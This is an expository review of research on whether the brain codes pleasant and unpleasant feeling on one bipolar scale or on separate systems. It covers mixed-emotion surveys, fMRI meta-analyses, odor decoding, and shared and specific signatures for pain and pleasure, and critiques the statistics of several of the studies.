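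The choice of words matters most for the best-known evidence of two dimensions. David Watson and Auke Tellegen developed a widely used questionnaire with one scale for states such as enthusiasm and another for states such as nervousness, and scores on the two are only weakly related. But both scales measure activated states. The positive scale leaves out serenity and happiness, and the negative scale leaves out melancholy.

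*The Phoenix of Bipolarity* (Russell and Carroll, 1999) uses algebra to show that a pleasant feeling and an unpleasant one can be uncorrelated even when pleasantness runs along a single line. Let x be pleasantness and y be activation, uncorrelated and in standard units, so that each has a variance of 1. Unpleasantness is then −x. Enthusiasm is pleasant and activated, or y + x, and nervousness is unpleasant and activated, or y − x. Their covariance is the variance of y minus the variance of x, which is 1 − 1 = 0, so enthusiasm and nervousness are uncorrelated.

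The same algebra explains an experiment in which imagining a lottery win raised scores on the positive scale but left scores on the negative scale unchanged. If imagining the win raises both pleasantness (x) and activation (y) by one unit, the positive score, y + x, rises by two and the negative score, y − x, stays the same.

Barrett and Russell (1998), in *Independence and Bipolarity in the Structure of Current Affect*, had already tried to reconcile the two camps along these lines. Watson and Tellegen (1999), replying to Russell and Carroll in *Issues in the dimensional structure of affect*, agreed that self-reports contain a dimension running from pleasant to unpleasant, and renamed their own scales "positive activation" and "negative activation". That removed the most popular argument for two dimensions, but Replication Index's *The Relationship between Positive Affect and Negative Affect*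 (2023) still describes the question as unresolved.

One disagreement was about moderate feelings. Watson and Tellegen thought that sadness fades gradually as happiness grows, so people often feel some of each. Russell and Carroll thought that even slight happiness rules out feeling sad at the same moment.

### Happy and sad at once

John Cacioppo and Gary Berntson proposed a version of the bivalent hypothesis in 1994. In their evaluative space model, one system responds to what is good for an animal and another to threats, and the two usually move in opposite directions but don't have to. When both are active at once, they guide action poorly, so Cacioppo and Berntson expected this state to be unpleasant, unstable and brief. Their model therefore predicts that feelings will look bipolar most of the time, with exceptions in emotionally complicated situations.

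Larsen and colleagues looked for mixed feelings in three situations. They surveyed 177 people, some before and others after watching *Life Is Beautiful*, a comedy about a father who hides the truth from his son in a concentration camp. They also surveyed 192 students, some on the day they moved out of their dormitories and others on a typical day, and 115 students, some just after graduating and others on a typical day. Everyone answered Carroll and Russell's yes-or-no questions, which should make false reports of mixed feelings less likely.

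| Situation | Happy and sad | Calm and tense | Relaxed and stressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the film | 10% | 9% | 19% |
| After the film | 44% | 12% | 9% |
| Typical day in November | 16% | 22% | 38% |
| Moving out | 54% | 17% | 20% |
| Typical day in July | 20% | 33% | 33% |
| Graduation | 50% | 21% | 23% |

Reports of other pairs of opposites did not rise, as they should have if people were saying yes to everything because they were distracted or emotional. The questions may also have prompted the feelings, by making people think of happy things when asked about happiness and sad things when asked about sadness. Larsen and colleagues reply that everyday life also offers plenty of both, so prompting should have produced mixed reports on typical days as well.

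The figures for typical days are still a problem, because 38% of students said they were both relaxed and stressed "right now" on an ordinary day in November. Either these opposites coexist surprisingly often, or many people answer such questions about more than the present moment. A graduate who is happy about the degree and sad about leaving friends might report both feelings without having them at the same moment.

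Reports of sadness also may not measure unpleasantness. Larsen and colleagues asked filmgoers whether they felt pleased and whether they felt displeased, which is closer to asking about valence itself. Only 8% said yes to both after the film, compared with 6% before it. Larsen and colleagues suggest that people used these words to judge the film rather than describe their mood. But the sadness at the end of a moving film may not be very unpleasant. If so, people did feel happy and sad together, but their overall feeling could still have been at one point on a line from bad to good.

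Reports of mixed feelings could also come from rapid switching. Larsen and colleagues cite an experiment in which rats that tasted sugar mixed with bitter quinine quickly alternated between the facial movements of acceptance and rejection. They take this as a sign that both systems were active, but we would also expect it from a single state that swings between good and bad.

To test whether people who report mixed emotions are only switching between happiness and sadness, *Further evidence for mixed emotions* had people report both continuously as events unfolded, and they still reported the two together. In a later experiment, people pressed one button when they felt happy and another when they felt sad. They held both down for longer during bittersweet scenes than during other scenes. These methods rule out switching over minutes or many seconds, but not switching too fast for people to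 notice and report.

Brain imaging has a similar limit. Anthony Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) scanned 27 people during an animated short film that was meant to be bittersweet, and had them mark when they had felt positive, negative or mixed. According to USC Dornsife, the team's college, the experiment was a way to find out whether mixed emotions have their own brain activity or people just switch back and forth between positive and negative ones. Mixed, purely positive and purely negative periods each had a consistent pattern of activity in the vmPFC and in the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobe. In the insula, only the purely positive and purely negative periods did. The British Psychological Society reports that the team concluded a mixed emotion is an experience of its own and not a blend of two others.

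A consistent pattern during mixed feelings doesn't by itself show that people feel happy and sad at the same time. The blood signal blurs events less than a few seconds apart, so someone who switched between happy and sad every second would show a steady average of the two patterns. The pattern for mixed feelings could count against switching only if it differed from any such average. The insula result is easier to interpret, because it suggests that a region can have reliable patterns for pleasant and unpleasant feelings without having one for mixed feelings.

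Neuroscience News describes an experiment in which material that was both disgusting and funny produced patterns of heart rate and skin conductance unlike those for either quality alone. But disgust and amusement are emotion categories, so the result could mean only that two emotions occurred together, which would not show that pleasantness has two dimensions.

According to *The CODA Model*, Russell later explained mixed emotions without relying on switching, attributing them to several evaluations of the same situation. A listener might enjoy the sound of a song but dislike its message, and call it a guilty pleasure. *Levels of Valence* (Shuman, Sander and Scherer, 2013) similarly distinguishes between micro and macro levels. At the micro level, a person separately evaluates how pleasant an event is, whether it helps their goals and whether it is morally good, and the answers can conflict.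 At the macro level, these evaluations combine into a single valence. Mixed feelings are therefore good evidence that the brain evaluates good and bad separately, but weaker evidence about whether it also combines those evaluations, and questionnaires are unlikely to settle that.

### What 397 scanning studies have in common

Lindquist and colleagues' meta-analysis, which favoured the workspace hypothesis, combined 397 studies published between 1993 and 2011, with 6,827 participants. Such studies usually publish peaks, the coordinates where activity differed most between two conditions. The team marked a 12-millimetre sphere around every peak. For each voxel, they then calculated the share of comparisons with a peak nearby, giving more weight to larger studies. To judge whether a share was higher than chance, they ran 5,000 simulations that scattered the clusters of peaks at random.

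The main analyses used 255 comparisons of unpleasant with neutral material and 110 of pleasant with neutral. Another 36 were designed to detect more activity during pleasant than unpleasant material, and 45 to detect the reverse. The team used these comparisons to build a test for each hypothesis.

| Hypothesis | What the team looked for | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Bipolar | Peaks more common for pleasant over unpleasant than for pleasant over neutral, or the same with the signs swapped | One cluster in the vmPFC and adjoining cingulate cortex, favouring pleasant |
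| Bivalent | Peaks more common for pleasant over unpleasant than for unpleasant over neutral, or the same with the signs swapped | No voxels |
| Affective workspace | Peaks common both for pleasant over neutral and for unpleasant over neutral | Amygdala, anterior insula, lateral OFC, ventral striatum, thalamus and other regions |

The team removed the workspace voxels before running the other two tests. Within the workspace, the left amygdala and left anterior insula responded to both pleasant and unpleasant material but had more peaks for unpleasant, and no part of the workspace had more peaks for pleasant.

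The vmPFC cluster is weaker support for a single line than it looks. If activity there rose steadily from bad through neutral to good, it would be lower for unpleasant material than for neutral. Studies comparing unpleasant with neutral would then almost never find a peak there, and the cluster should also have passed the bivalent test, but it didn't. A shortage of data is a poor explanation for this failure, because the bipolar test used the same 36 comparisons and set them against a smaller group. Unpleasant material probably also produced peaks there fairly often.

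Lindquist and colleagues also trained a decoder to tell from the whole-brain map of peaks whether a comparison involved pleasant or unpleasant material. They trained it on 160 comparisons, half of each kind, tested it on 40 others, and repeated the procedure 100 times with different selections. The decoder was right 52% of the time, no better than guessing.

These results count heavily against the idea of one large region for pleasure and another for displeasure. They say much less about finer codes, for several reasons:

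- A peak gives the location of a difference and nothing about the pattern around it. The spheres blur even the location, so two patches a centimetre apart, one for good and one for bad, would look like a single patch that responds to both.
- Few studies report decreases in activity, and the team left these out. The bipolar hypothesis predicts a decrease on one side of neutral, so they could test only half of it, as they acknowledge.
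- The database includes studies in which people looked at emotional faces or listened to emotional voices. Recognizing that someone else is afraid needn't feel unpleasant.

The team also excluded studies of reward and loss. This probably made little difference to the main finding, even though such studies might seem to be the best evidence for a common value signal. Lindquist and colleagues cite a separate meta-analysis of 142 such studies, in which Liu and colleagues (2011) found that largely the same regions responded to both reward and loss.

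### One set of data, two models

A single experiment can test more directly whether pleasant and unpleasant lie on one line by fitting rival models to the same scans. Mattek and colleagues did this with 26 people, who viewed 72 faces, scenes and sentences. The set included pleasant, unpleasant and neutral items, as well as ambiguous ones, such as expressions that could be read as good or bad. The team counted the ambiguous items as both positive and negative. Without them, positivity and negativity would have moved in opposite directions throughout the experiment, so the team could not have separated their effects.

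When the data were modelled with valence and arousal, 733 voxels tracked arousal and only 33 tracked valence. When the same data were modelled with positivity and negativity, 225 voxels tracked positivity and 420 tracked negativity. The voxels identified with the two models hardly overlapped.

All 33 valence voxels were in the right superior parietal lobule, near the top of the brain towards the back. This region also handles numbers and other magnitudes, so Mattek and colleagues suggest it may place events on something like a number line from bad to good. That would be a single line, but it might have more to do with how people judge an event than with how it makes them feel.

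Amygdala activity appeared to track arousal in the model with valence and arousal, but negativity in the model with positivity and negativity. Both signals were present, with negativity towards the outer side of the amygdala and arousal closer to the middle and top, so fitting only one model would have missed one of them.

Mattek and colleagues take the lack of overlap as a sign that all four dimensions are partly independent. Some of that lack of overlap may result from the statistical threshold. Because the axes of one model are at roughly 45 degrees to those of the other, a voxel that responds only to positivity also responds to both valence and arousal, but at about 0.7 times the strength. If it only just passes the threshold for positivity, it would fail it for the other two. The two models could therefore produce separate maps even if they described the same activity equally well.

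This doesn't explain why so few voxels tracked valence. If most of the brain's emotional signals ran along one line, more voxels should have fit the valence model than the positivity and negativity model, but far fewer did. However, these tests measured average activity one voxel at a time, and a line could still exist in the pattern across many voxels.

### 160 smells in three people

The most direct way to test whether pleasant and unpleasant lie on one line in such patterns is to train a decoder on pleasant things only and see whether it can rank unpleasant ones. *Separable and integrated pleasantness coding for appetitive and aversive odors* (2026), by Vivek Sagar, Christina Zelano and Thorsten Kahnt, does this with smells. Only three people took part, but each spent about 18 hours in the scanner and completed more than 4,300 trials. On each trial, the person sniffed one of 160 chemicals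 and rated one of several properties, including pleasantness, which was rated from −10 to 10. They rated about 42% of the smells pleasant and 58% unpleasant.

The team studied the amygdala, the OFC, the vmPFC and the piriform cortex, which receives signals almost directly from the nose's first relay in the brain. They first used the usual methods, sorting trials into seven levels of pleasantness and using RSA to test for valence and salience together. The patterns reflected valence in all four regions, and salience in all but the piriform cortex. Decoders trained on the full range of smells could also predict both valence and salience from single trials in every region.

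Each region could pass these tests by representing pleasantness on a single line from bad to good or by using two separate axes, as the example with three codes in the first section showed. A decoder might also succeed just by telling pleasant smells from unpleasant ones, without tracking how pleasant any of them was.

Sagar and colleagues therefore trained separate decoders on pleasant and unpleasant smells. They tested each on smells of the same sign and on smells of the opposite sign. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual pleasantness, averaged over the three people.

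| Region | All smells | Pleasant only | Unpleasant only | Trained on one sign, tested on the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piriform cortex | 0.071 | 0.051 | 0.158 | −0.037 |
| Amygdala | 0.103 | 0.059 | 0.174 | −0.025 |
| OFC | 0.145 | 0.190 | 0.211 | −0.068 |
| vmPFC | 0.113 | 0.155 | 0.162 | −0.034 |

Every figure in the first three columns is significantly above zero. The figures in the last column should be positive if a region codes smells on a single line from bad to good, zero if it has separate codes for good and bad, and negative if it has a shared code for salience. None of the four is positive, and only the OFC's is significantly negative (P = 0.002), which means the OFC decoder tended to treat very unpleasant smells like very pleasant ones. Sagar and colleagues conclude that the piriform cortex and amygdala have separate codes for good and bad smells, and that the OFC combines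 them into a measure of salience.

Evidence from the OFC and vmPFC also counts against a single line. Decoders there did better when the smells were all pleasant or all unpleasant than when they covered the full range. If pleasantness ran along one line, the full range should have been easier to decode, because it includes bigger differences.

### How much three people can show

A correlation of −0.068 accounts for about half a percent of the variation in pleasantness. Single-trial scanner data are very noisy, so small correlations are normal, and even the strongest in the table is only 0.211. Still, decoding between pleasant and unpleasant in the OFC was about a third as strong as decoding within one or the other. A salience code therefore accounts for at most part of what the region represents.

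The P values also treat each trial as independent evidence, so they apply to these three people and give little indication of how many other brains work the same way. Even for these three people, the P values are probably too small, because each smell was presented about 27 times and an odd response to a few smells could affect hundreds of trials.

The contrast between regions is less certain still. By the team's method, the 95% interval runs from about −0.11 to −0.03 for the OFC and from about −0.07 to 0.02 for the amygdala. These overlap a good deal, so the data don't show that the OFC differs from the amygdala. When the team divided the ventral prefrontal cortex into six parts, only area 11 had a significantly negative result (P = 0.012), and it would not pass a standard correction for six comparisons, which requires a P value below about 0.008.

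The comparison between columns has another problem, because the team held back trials for testing, not whole smells. A decoder trained and tested within one sign could score well partly by recognising smells it had already learned, which was impossible across signs because the two sets had no smells in common. Some of the drop from 0.17 to zero in the amygdala may therefore reflect the loss of familiar smells rather than a change of code at the neutral point. This can't explain the OFC's negative result, since unfamiliar smells alone would push the score towards zero, not below it.

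The experiment does make it unlikely that there is a strong valence line with little salience alongside it. In all four regions, the top of the 95% interval is below 0.02, whereas decoding within one sign reached at least 0.15 for unpleasant smells. But a salience signal of equal or greater strength could be hiding a valence line, as in the last example of the first section. The RSA is some evidence for this. In the OFC, with both in the same regression, the coefficient was 0.57 for valence and 0.30 for salience. The simplest reading of the cross-decoding is that salience is shared and valence is not, but the OFC may represent both, at least enough to separate good smells from bad ones.

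### The amygdala's supposed line

Jin, Zelano and colleagues (2015) had earlier reached a different conclusion in *Human Amygdala Represents the Complete Spectrum of Subjective Valence*. They scanned ten people smelling nine chemicals that ranged from unpleasant to pleasant, and concluded that the amygdala has a one-dimensional valence code. They suggest that such a code would be useful because context, attention and learning could shift the boundary between good and bad.

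*Valence Encoding Signals in the Human Amygdala and the Willingness to Eat* supports the same view with pictures of food. The closer two pictures were in how pleasant people found them, the more similar the patterns they evoked in the amygdala. The patterns also predicted how pleasant a food was when people were deciding whether they wanted to eat it and were not being asked about pleasantness. This makes it less likely that the signal comes only from preparing a rating.

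The conflict with the newer experiment is mostly about method. Both studies compare the similarity of patterns across the whole range from bad to good, which can't distinguish one axis from two. Sagar and colleagues also found what looked like continuous valence in the amygdala when they used this kind of method. It disappeared only when they trained a model on one sign of valence, pleasant or unpleasant, and tested it on the other. The earlier results are therefore probably real, but they don't show that valence is coded along a single axis.

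The disagreement may also arise because studies outline the amygdala differently. In their experiment with photographs, Bo and colleagues found that nearly all the voxels in the core of the amygdala favoured unpleasant pictures. When they widened the region to include the surrounding tissue, the share that favoured pleasant pictures grew from 1.2% to 18.9%, and most of those voxels were outside the core. An analysis that includes the surrounding tissue could therefore find codes for both pleasant and unpleasant pictures, while one limited to the core would find mainly a response to unpleasant ones.

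If activity falls as pictures become more pleasant, the core could have a bipolar code, or it could equally be responding only to unpleasantness, which is already at its minimum for neutral pictures. Bo and colleagues fitted a straight line through all 60 pictures, and that line would slope downward in either case. Checking whether activity keeps falling between neutral and very pleasant pictures would help separate the two explanations. Even a clear answer would apply only to voxels, because researchers recording from animals have found neurons that respond to good things right beside neurons that respond to bad things in the amygdala.

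### Gains and losses in the orbitofrontal cortex

The conflict is sharper in the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC), where earlier evidence did point to a shared value code for good and bad outcomes. In *Disentangling neural representations of value and salience in the human brain* (2014), Kahnt and colleagues used cues that predicted good and bad monetary outcomes. According to Sagar and colleagues, OFC patterns represented value across both kinds of cue, and studies of decision-making have generally found overlapping value codes for good and bad outcomes there. They call the absence of such a code for smells surprising.

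Average activity also points to a value signal. The review *Impact of appetitive and aversive outcomes on brain responses* describes an experiment in which people saw foods, from ones they strongly disliked to ones they strongly liked, and decided whether they would eat each one after the scan. Activity in the medial OFC rose steadily with how much people liked the food. The insula and the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex responded more to both extremes than to foods in between, as a salience signal would. The ventral striatum showed some of both patterns. Zhang and colleagues also found value signals in the vmPFC while people expected different kinds of rewards and punishments.

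In these experiments, a cue for money or a picture of food was a prediction, whereas in the smell experiment the smell was itself the good or bad experience. People in the food task also had to make a decision, which is a reason for the brain to put good and bad on the same scale. Sagar and colleagues suggest that the ventral prefrontal cortex may code smells differently from other things, mainly representing how much a smell matters.

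A simpler possibility is that the OFC carries both valence and salience in all these tasks, in different proportions. Salience might dominate when people smell something foul, because it is hard to ignore, and cross-decoding would then be negative. A cue for a small loss of money is easier to ignore, so valence might dominate and make cross-decoding positive. An experiment could test this by having the same people smell the same chemicals at several strengths and then choose between them. If the proportions explain the conflict, the OFC's cross-decoding should rise from negative towards positive as the smells become fainter or people start to choose. If it stays negative throughout, smell would be a real exception to the value signals found with money and food.

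## Whether pain, other unpleasant experiences and pleasure share a code

A foul smell, a burn and a photograph of an injury are all unpleasant, but the brain might represent their unpleasantness differently. If it does, a single scale from bad to good would have no common negative end. Pain is the hardest case because pain signals travel through their own nerves and spinal pathways, so results from smells or pictures may not apply to it.

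### Heat, pressure, noise and pictures

In one experiment, 55 people underwent four kinds of unpleasant experience in the same scanning session: a hot plate on the hand, pressure on the thumbnail, the sound of a knife scraping a bottle, and photographs of things such as injuries and waste. Each kind came in four strengths (45 to 48 °C for the plate), with six trials at each strength. After every trial, people rated how much they wanted to avoid the experience in future, from 0 ("not at all") to 1 ("most").

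The researchers averaged the trials at each strength and fitted five models to activity across the whole brain. The common model was trained to predict the ratings for all four kinds of experience. Each of the other models was trained to predict the ratings for one kind and zero for the other three. The table shows how well the models' predictions correlated with the ratings of people whose data were not used in training.

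| Experience | Common model | Specific model |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| Heat | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Scraping sound | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| Pictures | 0.49 | 0.64 |

These correlations are much higher than those for smells partly because averaging six trials removes a lot of noise. The common model relied on the OFC, the medial prefrontal cortex, the midcingulate cortex, the anterior insula, the ventral striatum and the amygdala. The specific models relied mostly on early sensory areas, such as the auditory cortex for the scraping sound. Each specific model predicted ratings for its own kind of experience about five times as well as ratings for the other kinds.

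The specific models might track sensation rather than unpleasantness. A hotter plate feels both hotter and worse, so a model that tracked only the heat would still predict the unpleasantness ratings. The picture model is harder to explain this way, because photographs have no single intensity that can be turned up like heat. But the worst photographs may show different things from the milder ones, so the model could be tracking content.

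The researchers also estimated how much of the variation in each person's ratings each model explained. They concluded that the common and specific models contributed about equally, and that unpleasant experience therefore can't be reduced to a single dimension such as valence.

| Experience | Common model only | Specific model only | Shared by both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure | 33% | 34% | 10% | 77% |
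| Heat | 31% | 23% | 32% | 86% |
| Scraping sound | 34% | 29% | 5% | 68% |
| Pictures | 21% | 32% | 25% | 78% |
| Two sets of random numbers | 33% | 33% | 0% | 67% |

The last row, which is not from the experiment, shows why the equal split means little. Each person had only four averaged ratings for each kind of experience. A regression with two predictors and an intercept fits four points so easily that random predictors would explain two thirds of the variation on average, one third each. The figures for pressure and sound are close to these values. Those for heat and pictures are further away, mainly because the two models overlap more.

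The correlations in the first table don't have this problem, because random predictions would give an average correlation of zero. The experiment is therefore good evidence that both a common pattern and specific patterns exist, but it provides little evidence about their relative importance.

### How much unpleasantness the common model covers

Wanting to avoid something differs slightly from finding it unpleasant. Someone might want to avoid a mild burn because it could damage the skin, or be glad to rewatch a sad film. A model that predicts avoidance might therefore track motivation more than how unpleasant an experience feels.

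The researchers tested the models, without refitting them, on 401 other people, some of whom had rated unpleasantness instead of avoidance. Among 32 people who rated the unpleasantness of painful heat, the common model's output correlated with the ratings at 0.55, so the model probably does not depend on the wording of the avoidance question.

The common model's predictions were less consistent for sounds. It predicted ratings of the scraping sound in one new group (r = 0.33) but not reliably in another (r = 0.13). It failed with recordings of people crying and of gunshots (r = −0.07), which are unpleasant because of what they mean, and so did the model for sounds. The common model, which does work for burns, may therefore cover only part of what people mean by unpleasantness, although the group that heard the crying and gunshots was small.

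The common model seems to track something more specific than salience. In a group of 95 people, unpleasant pictures raised its output 0.86 standard deviations above the level for neutral pictures, while pleasant pictures raised it by only 0.07. In the original group, the pleasant and unpleasant pictures were about equally arousing, and the model's output didn't reliably track how pleasant the pleasant ones were. Painful heat also raised the output and harmless warmth did not, but this is a weaker test because gentle warmth is hardly salient.

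The results for pleasant pictures also count against a single dimension, because pleasant pictures should then have pushed the output below neutral. The researchers conclude that the brain has separable systems for negative and positive feeling. One of their supplementary results fits that conclusion less well. When they trained a model on how unpleasant the unpleasant pictures were, its output tended to fall as the pleasant pictures became more pleasant (r = −0.41). A single dimension would produce such a fall, though the researchers count it as a failure to predict pleasantness. The corresponding model for pleasant pictures showed little of this pattern (r = −0.11).

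### A signature for pictures that mostly ignores pain

A model that isn't trained to find a common pattern may not use one. Chang, Gianaros and colleagues (2015), in *A Sensitive and Specific Neural Signature for Picture-Induced Negative Affect*, trained a model on 121 people who looked at photographs and rated how negative they felt from 1 to 5. They tested it on 61 other people, averaging each person's brain activity at each rating. Within each person, the model's output correlated with the five ratings at 0.92 on average.

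The team also applied the model to 28 people who had felt painful heat in a different experiment. It distinguished strong pain from mild pain only 61% of the time, which was not reliably better than chance. The Neurologic Pain Signature, a separate model for pain, did so 82% of the time. The two models' brain maps were almost uncorrelated (−0.01), even within the insula (−0.05) and the anterior cingulate (0.04), which respond to both kinds of experience. In the amygdala, the correlation was modest (0.21).

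Chang and colleagues tested whether the picture model just relies on vision by retraining it without the occipital lobe, where most visual processing takes place. It predicted the ratings nearly as well. As further evidence that it doesn't just rely on vision, they point to the mismatch within the insula and cingulate, neither of which is mainly a visual area.

The separation is less complete than the 61% suggests. The same paper reports that the picture model's output correlated with pain ratings at 0.64 on average. Both figures can hold because a correlation within one person can be high if the output rises steadily, even if only slightly. The 61% came from applying one cut-off to everyone, and differences between people could easily hide a slight rise. One part of the model, covering areas of the amygdala and insula, distinguished strong from mild pain 75% of the time. The picture model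 may therefore contain a weak signal that also responds to pain, alongside a much stronger one that doesn't.

This would also reconcile the results of the picture model with those of the common model. Training only on pictures selects the signals that best predict picture ratings, which may be specific to pictures even if a shared signal exists. The common model was also trained on pain, so its training favoured signals that the experiences had in common.

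Unpleasant pictures don't seem to activate pain patterns either, so the feeling they cause is apparently not a mild form of pain. *Brain mediators of negative affect-induced physical symptom reporting in patients* tested 30 people with persistent bodily symptoms and 30 healthy people. In both groups, unpleasant pictures strongly activated the signature that Chang and colleagues had found. They did not activate a second pain signature, which predicts how much pain people feel beyond what the strength of the stimulus explains.

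### The argument that pain and pleasure overlap

Many researchers assume that pain and pleasure belong on one scale. In *Pain and Pleasure*, Leknes and Tracey treat hedonic feelings as a simple continuum from extremely unpleasant to extremely pleasant. Brain scans show that pain and pleasure both activate the OFC, insula, amygdala, striatum and many other regions, but as with pictures and tastes, this overlap is weak evidence of a shared code.

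Better evidence comes from the way pain and pleasure affect each other. Pleasant smells, pictures, music and food can reduce pain. Pain also reduces the appetite for tasty food, and morphine restores it. People with chronic pain often lose the ability to enjoy everyday pleasures.

The brain's own opioids provide a possible mechanism. Both painful and pleasant events release them, and drugs that activate mu opioid receptors make sweet tastes more pleasant and pain less unpleasant. Naloxone, which blocks these receptors, makes food less pleasant and cancels the pain relief that pleasure brings. We would expect one chemical system to increase pleasure and relieve pain if the two lay on a single dimension.

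But two separate systems could produce all of this by inhibiting each other, which the bivalent hypothesis allows. They could also both use opioids, just as a heater and a fridge can share a power supply. A drug that acts on both systems doesn't show that they represent feeling in the same way. (Experiments on rodents have located some of the places where opioids increase signs of pleasure.)

Pleasure may not reduce pain by cancelling it out. In Howard Fields's Motivation-Decision Model, anything more important for survival than a pain should suppress that pain, whether it is a large reward or a greater threat. Stress can relieve pain, as the model predicts. If good and bad simply added up on a single scale, danger should make an injury feel worse, so importance explains this relief more easily than valence does. But fear can also make pain worse, so the model doesn't account for every case.

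### Relief from pain

Relief seems to connect pain and pleasure more directly. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Brain representations of affective valence and intensity in sustained pleasure and pain*, note that the end of pain often feels pleasant and the absence of pleasure unpleasant. They infer that some brain systems must integrate pain and pleasure.

Placebo treatments suggest that pain relief and reward are related. In one experiment, people got more pain relief from a placebo if their nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, responded more strongly to the prospect of winning money. The response to money accounted for 28% of the variation in relief between people. Because this response occurred while they were waiting for a reward, the link may depend more on expecting something good than on enjoying it.

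Relief is also compatible with either a single scale from bad to good or separate systems for pain and pleasure. Suppose a burn fades from −6 to −2, where 0 is neutral. On a single scale, the feeling has improved by four points but is still unpleasant. If the systems are separate, fading pain might activate the pleasure system while some pain remains, so the person would feel both at once. A decoder trained only on ordinary pleasures could help distinguish these possibilities. As the burn fades, the decoder's output should rise but stay below neutral if there is a single scale, and go above neutral before the pain has gone if the systems are separate.

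### Chilli and chocolate

Few experiments have compared pain and pleasure in the same people. Lee and colleagues scanned 58 volunteers three times. Through the same mouthpiece, the volunteers received capsaicin, the chemical that makes chillies burn, in one scan, liquid chocolate in another, and neither in the third. Each scan lasted 14.5 minutes, and the volunteers continuously rated how pleasant or unpleasant they felt. Because both liquids went into the mouth, the two experiences differed in fewer other ways than, say, a burn on the hand and a pleasant photograph would.

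The team divided each scan into 34 periods of 25 seconds and looked at 48 brain regions that earlier research had linked to pain or pleasure. For each region, they trained one model to predict ratings during the chilli scan and another for the chocolate scan. Both models predicted ratings in seven regions: the amygdala, the lower front part of the insula, the posterior OFC, part of the vmPFC and three areas of the lateral prefrontal cortex. The correlations between predicted and actual ratings were small, between 0.09 and 0.18.

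Activity in four other regions, including the anterior OFC and part of the midcingulate cortex, predicted only pain. Activity in another four, including the longer folds of the insula, predicted only pleasure. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that these regions may not be dedicated to pain or pleasure. The pain regions could track the chilli's salience, for example, and the pleasure regions could track the chocolate's taste.

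The team then combined the seven shared regions and trained two models on all three scans. One predicted valence, using the ratings with their signs. The other predicted salience, which the team calls affective intensity, using the same ratings without their signs. They also tested both models on a separate group of 62 people.

| Model | All scans | Chilli | Chocolate | New group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
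| Salience | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Valence | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

Every correlation in the table is statistically significant, but those for valence are very weak. A correlation of 0.11 accounts for about 1% of the variation in ratings, compared with about 6% for salience. Although eating chocolate and feeling chilli burn are very different experiences, a decoder trained just to tell the two scans apart using these regions was right 64% of the time, only just better than chance (P = 0.048).

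The design may explain part of the advantage for salience. Both liquids came in the middle of the scan, with water before and after, so a signal that responded to the arrival of any strong flavour would roughly track the salience of both, even if it had nothing to do with feeling.

The valence model was trained on chilli and chocolate together, so it does not establish that the brain represents both on a single dimension. Training a model on chocolate alone and testing it on chilli, the kind of test used for smells, would help show whether it does.

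The locations of the two signals are more informative, because the salience and valence models relied on largely different voxels, even within the same region. The insula contributed more to salience and the vmPFC more to valence. If the shared regions had only one set of voxels for pain and another for pleasure, both models would have had to rely on those same voxels. The results therefore fit a brain with separate axes for valence and salience better than one with separate axes for pain and pleasure.

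However, the argument depends on voxels that passed a statistical threshold, and the valence model is so weak that it has few reliable voxels to compare. A model can also give weight to a voxel only because doing so cancels out noise in other voxels, so the weights don't directly show where the brain represents valence.

It is also unclear whether the seven regions are special. The other 41 regions predicted salience almost as well (r = 0.24). They did not reliably predict valence (r = 0.07), but the difference from the seven regions' r of 0.11 could be due to chance. Chilli was also more unpleasant than chocolate was pleasant, so the team balanced the ratings by leaving out some data, which tended to remove the most painful moments. The comparison therefore provides the least evidence about severe pain, where a special code might matter most.

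### Expecting heat, salt or sugar

Taste lets researchers vary pain and pleasantness separately, because salty water is unpleasant but not painful, and sugar water is neither. In *Domain-General Neural Effects of Associative Learning and Expectations on Pain*, Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2025) assigned 60 people to receive painful heat, strong salt solution or sugar solution, and analyzed brain responses from 52 of them. Each person learned that one visual cue came before a strong stimulus and another before a weak one. Later, the same medium stimulus sometimes followed either cue.

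The experiment also tested the common model from the experiment with heat, pressure, sounds and pictures. The model's output was higher for strong heat than for weak, and higher for strong salt than for weak, by similar amounts (0.042 and 0.034). It did not reliably rise with sugar. The model's training had not included taste, so its response to salt is some of the best evidence that different kinds of unpleasantness share a pattern.

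The Neurologic Pain Signature, by contrast, responded about twice as strongly to heat as to salt. Because it responded to both, it is not purely a signature of pain. People rated the salt as more intense than the heat, so greater intensity can't explain the stronger response to heat. The brain therefore seems to respond to painful heat with both a pattern that salt also evokes and a stronger one that is mostly specific to pain.

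The result for sugar is harder to interpret because the strongest sugar was less intense than the strongest salt, as the scanner's tubing couldn't carry very concentrated sugar solution. The common model's lack of response to sugar could be due to sugar's pleasantness or just its weaker taste. When Zhao and colleagues compared all three groups directly, they found no significant difference in the common model's response, and a Bayesian analysis favoured neither a difference nor its absence.

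Zhao and colleagues mainly asked whether expectations work the same way for pain and pleasure. People rated the medium stimulus as more intense after the cue for a strong stimulus (5.2 out of 10) than after the other cue (4.6), and this effect did not differ reliably between the three groups. The pleasantness ratings are harder to interpret. Expecting something strong should make heat and salt less pleasant but sugar more pleasant, yet the effect on pleasantness did not differ reliably between the groups either. Perhaps the sugar cue didn't affect pleasantness as expected, or the groups were too small to reveal a reversal. In either case, the lack of a difference is weak evidence for a shared mechanism.

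While people waited for the stimulus, activity in the medial orbitofrontal cortex dropped more after the cue for a weak stimulus than after the cue for a strong one, in all three groups. Zhao and colleagues connect this with a general signal for expected value. But the strong stimulus was the worse outcome for the heat and salt groups and the better one for the sugar group, so a value signal should have reversed direction in the sugar group. Because it didn't, the activity looks more like a signal for how strong the coming experience will be. The effect also fell short of the study's stricter statistical threshold.

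The cues' effects on intensity and pleasantness ratings also appeared to involve different regions. Activity in the left insula partly accounted for the effect on intensity, but only at a lenient threshold. Activity in the right thalamus partly accounted for the effect on pleasantness, a result that survived correction but involved just two voxels.

### Pain without distress

Studies of brain damage can also help test whether pain and unpleasantness are separate. In 1928 Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel described a woman who could tell sharp from dull all over her body but seemed indifferent to pain. She barely reacted when they pricked, pinched or struck her, and she never tried to avoid it. Schilder had described eleven such cases by 1930, according to *Pain asymbolia*, a history of the condition. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* puts the total at about 30.

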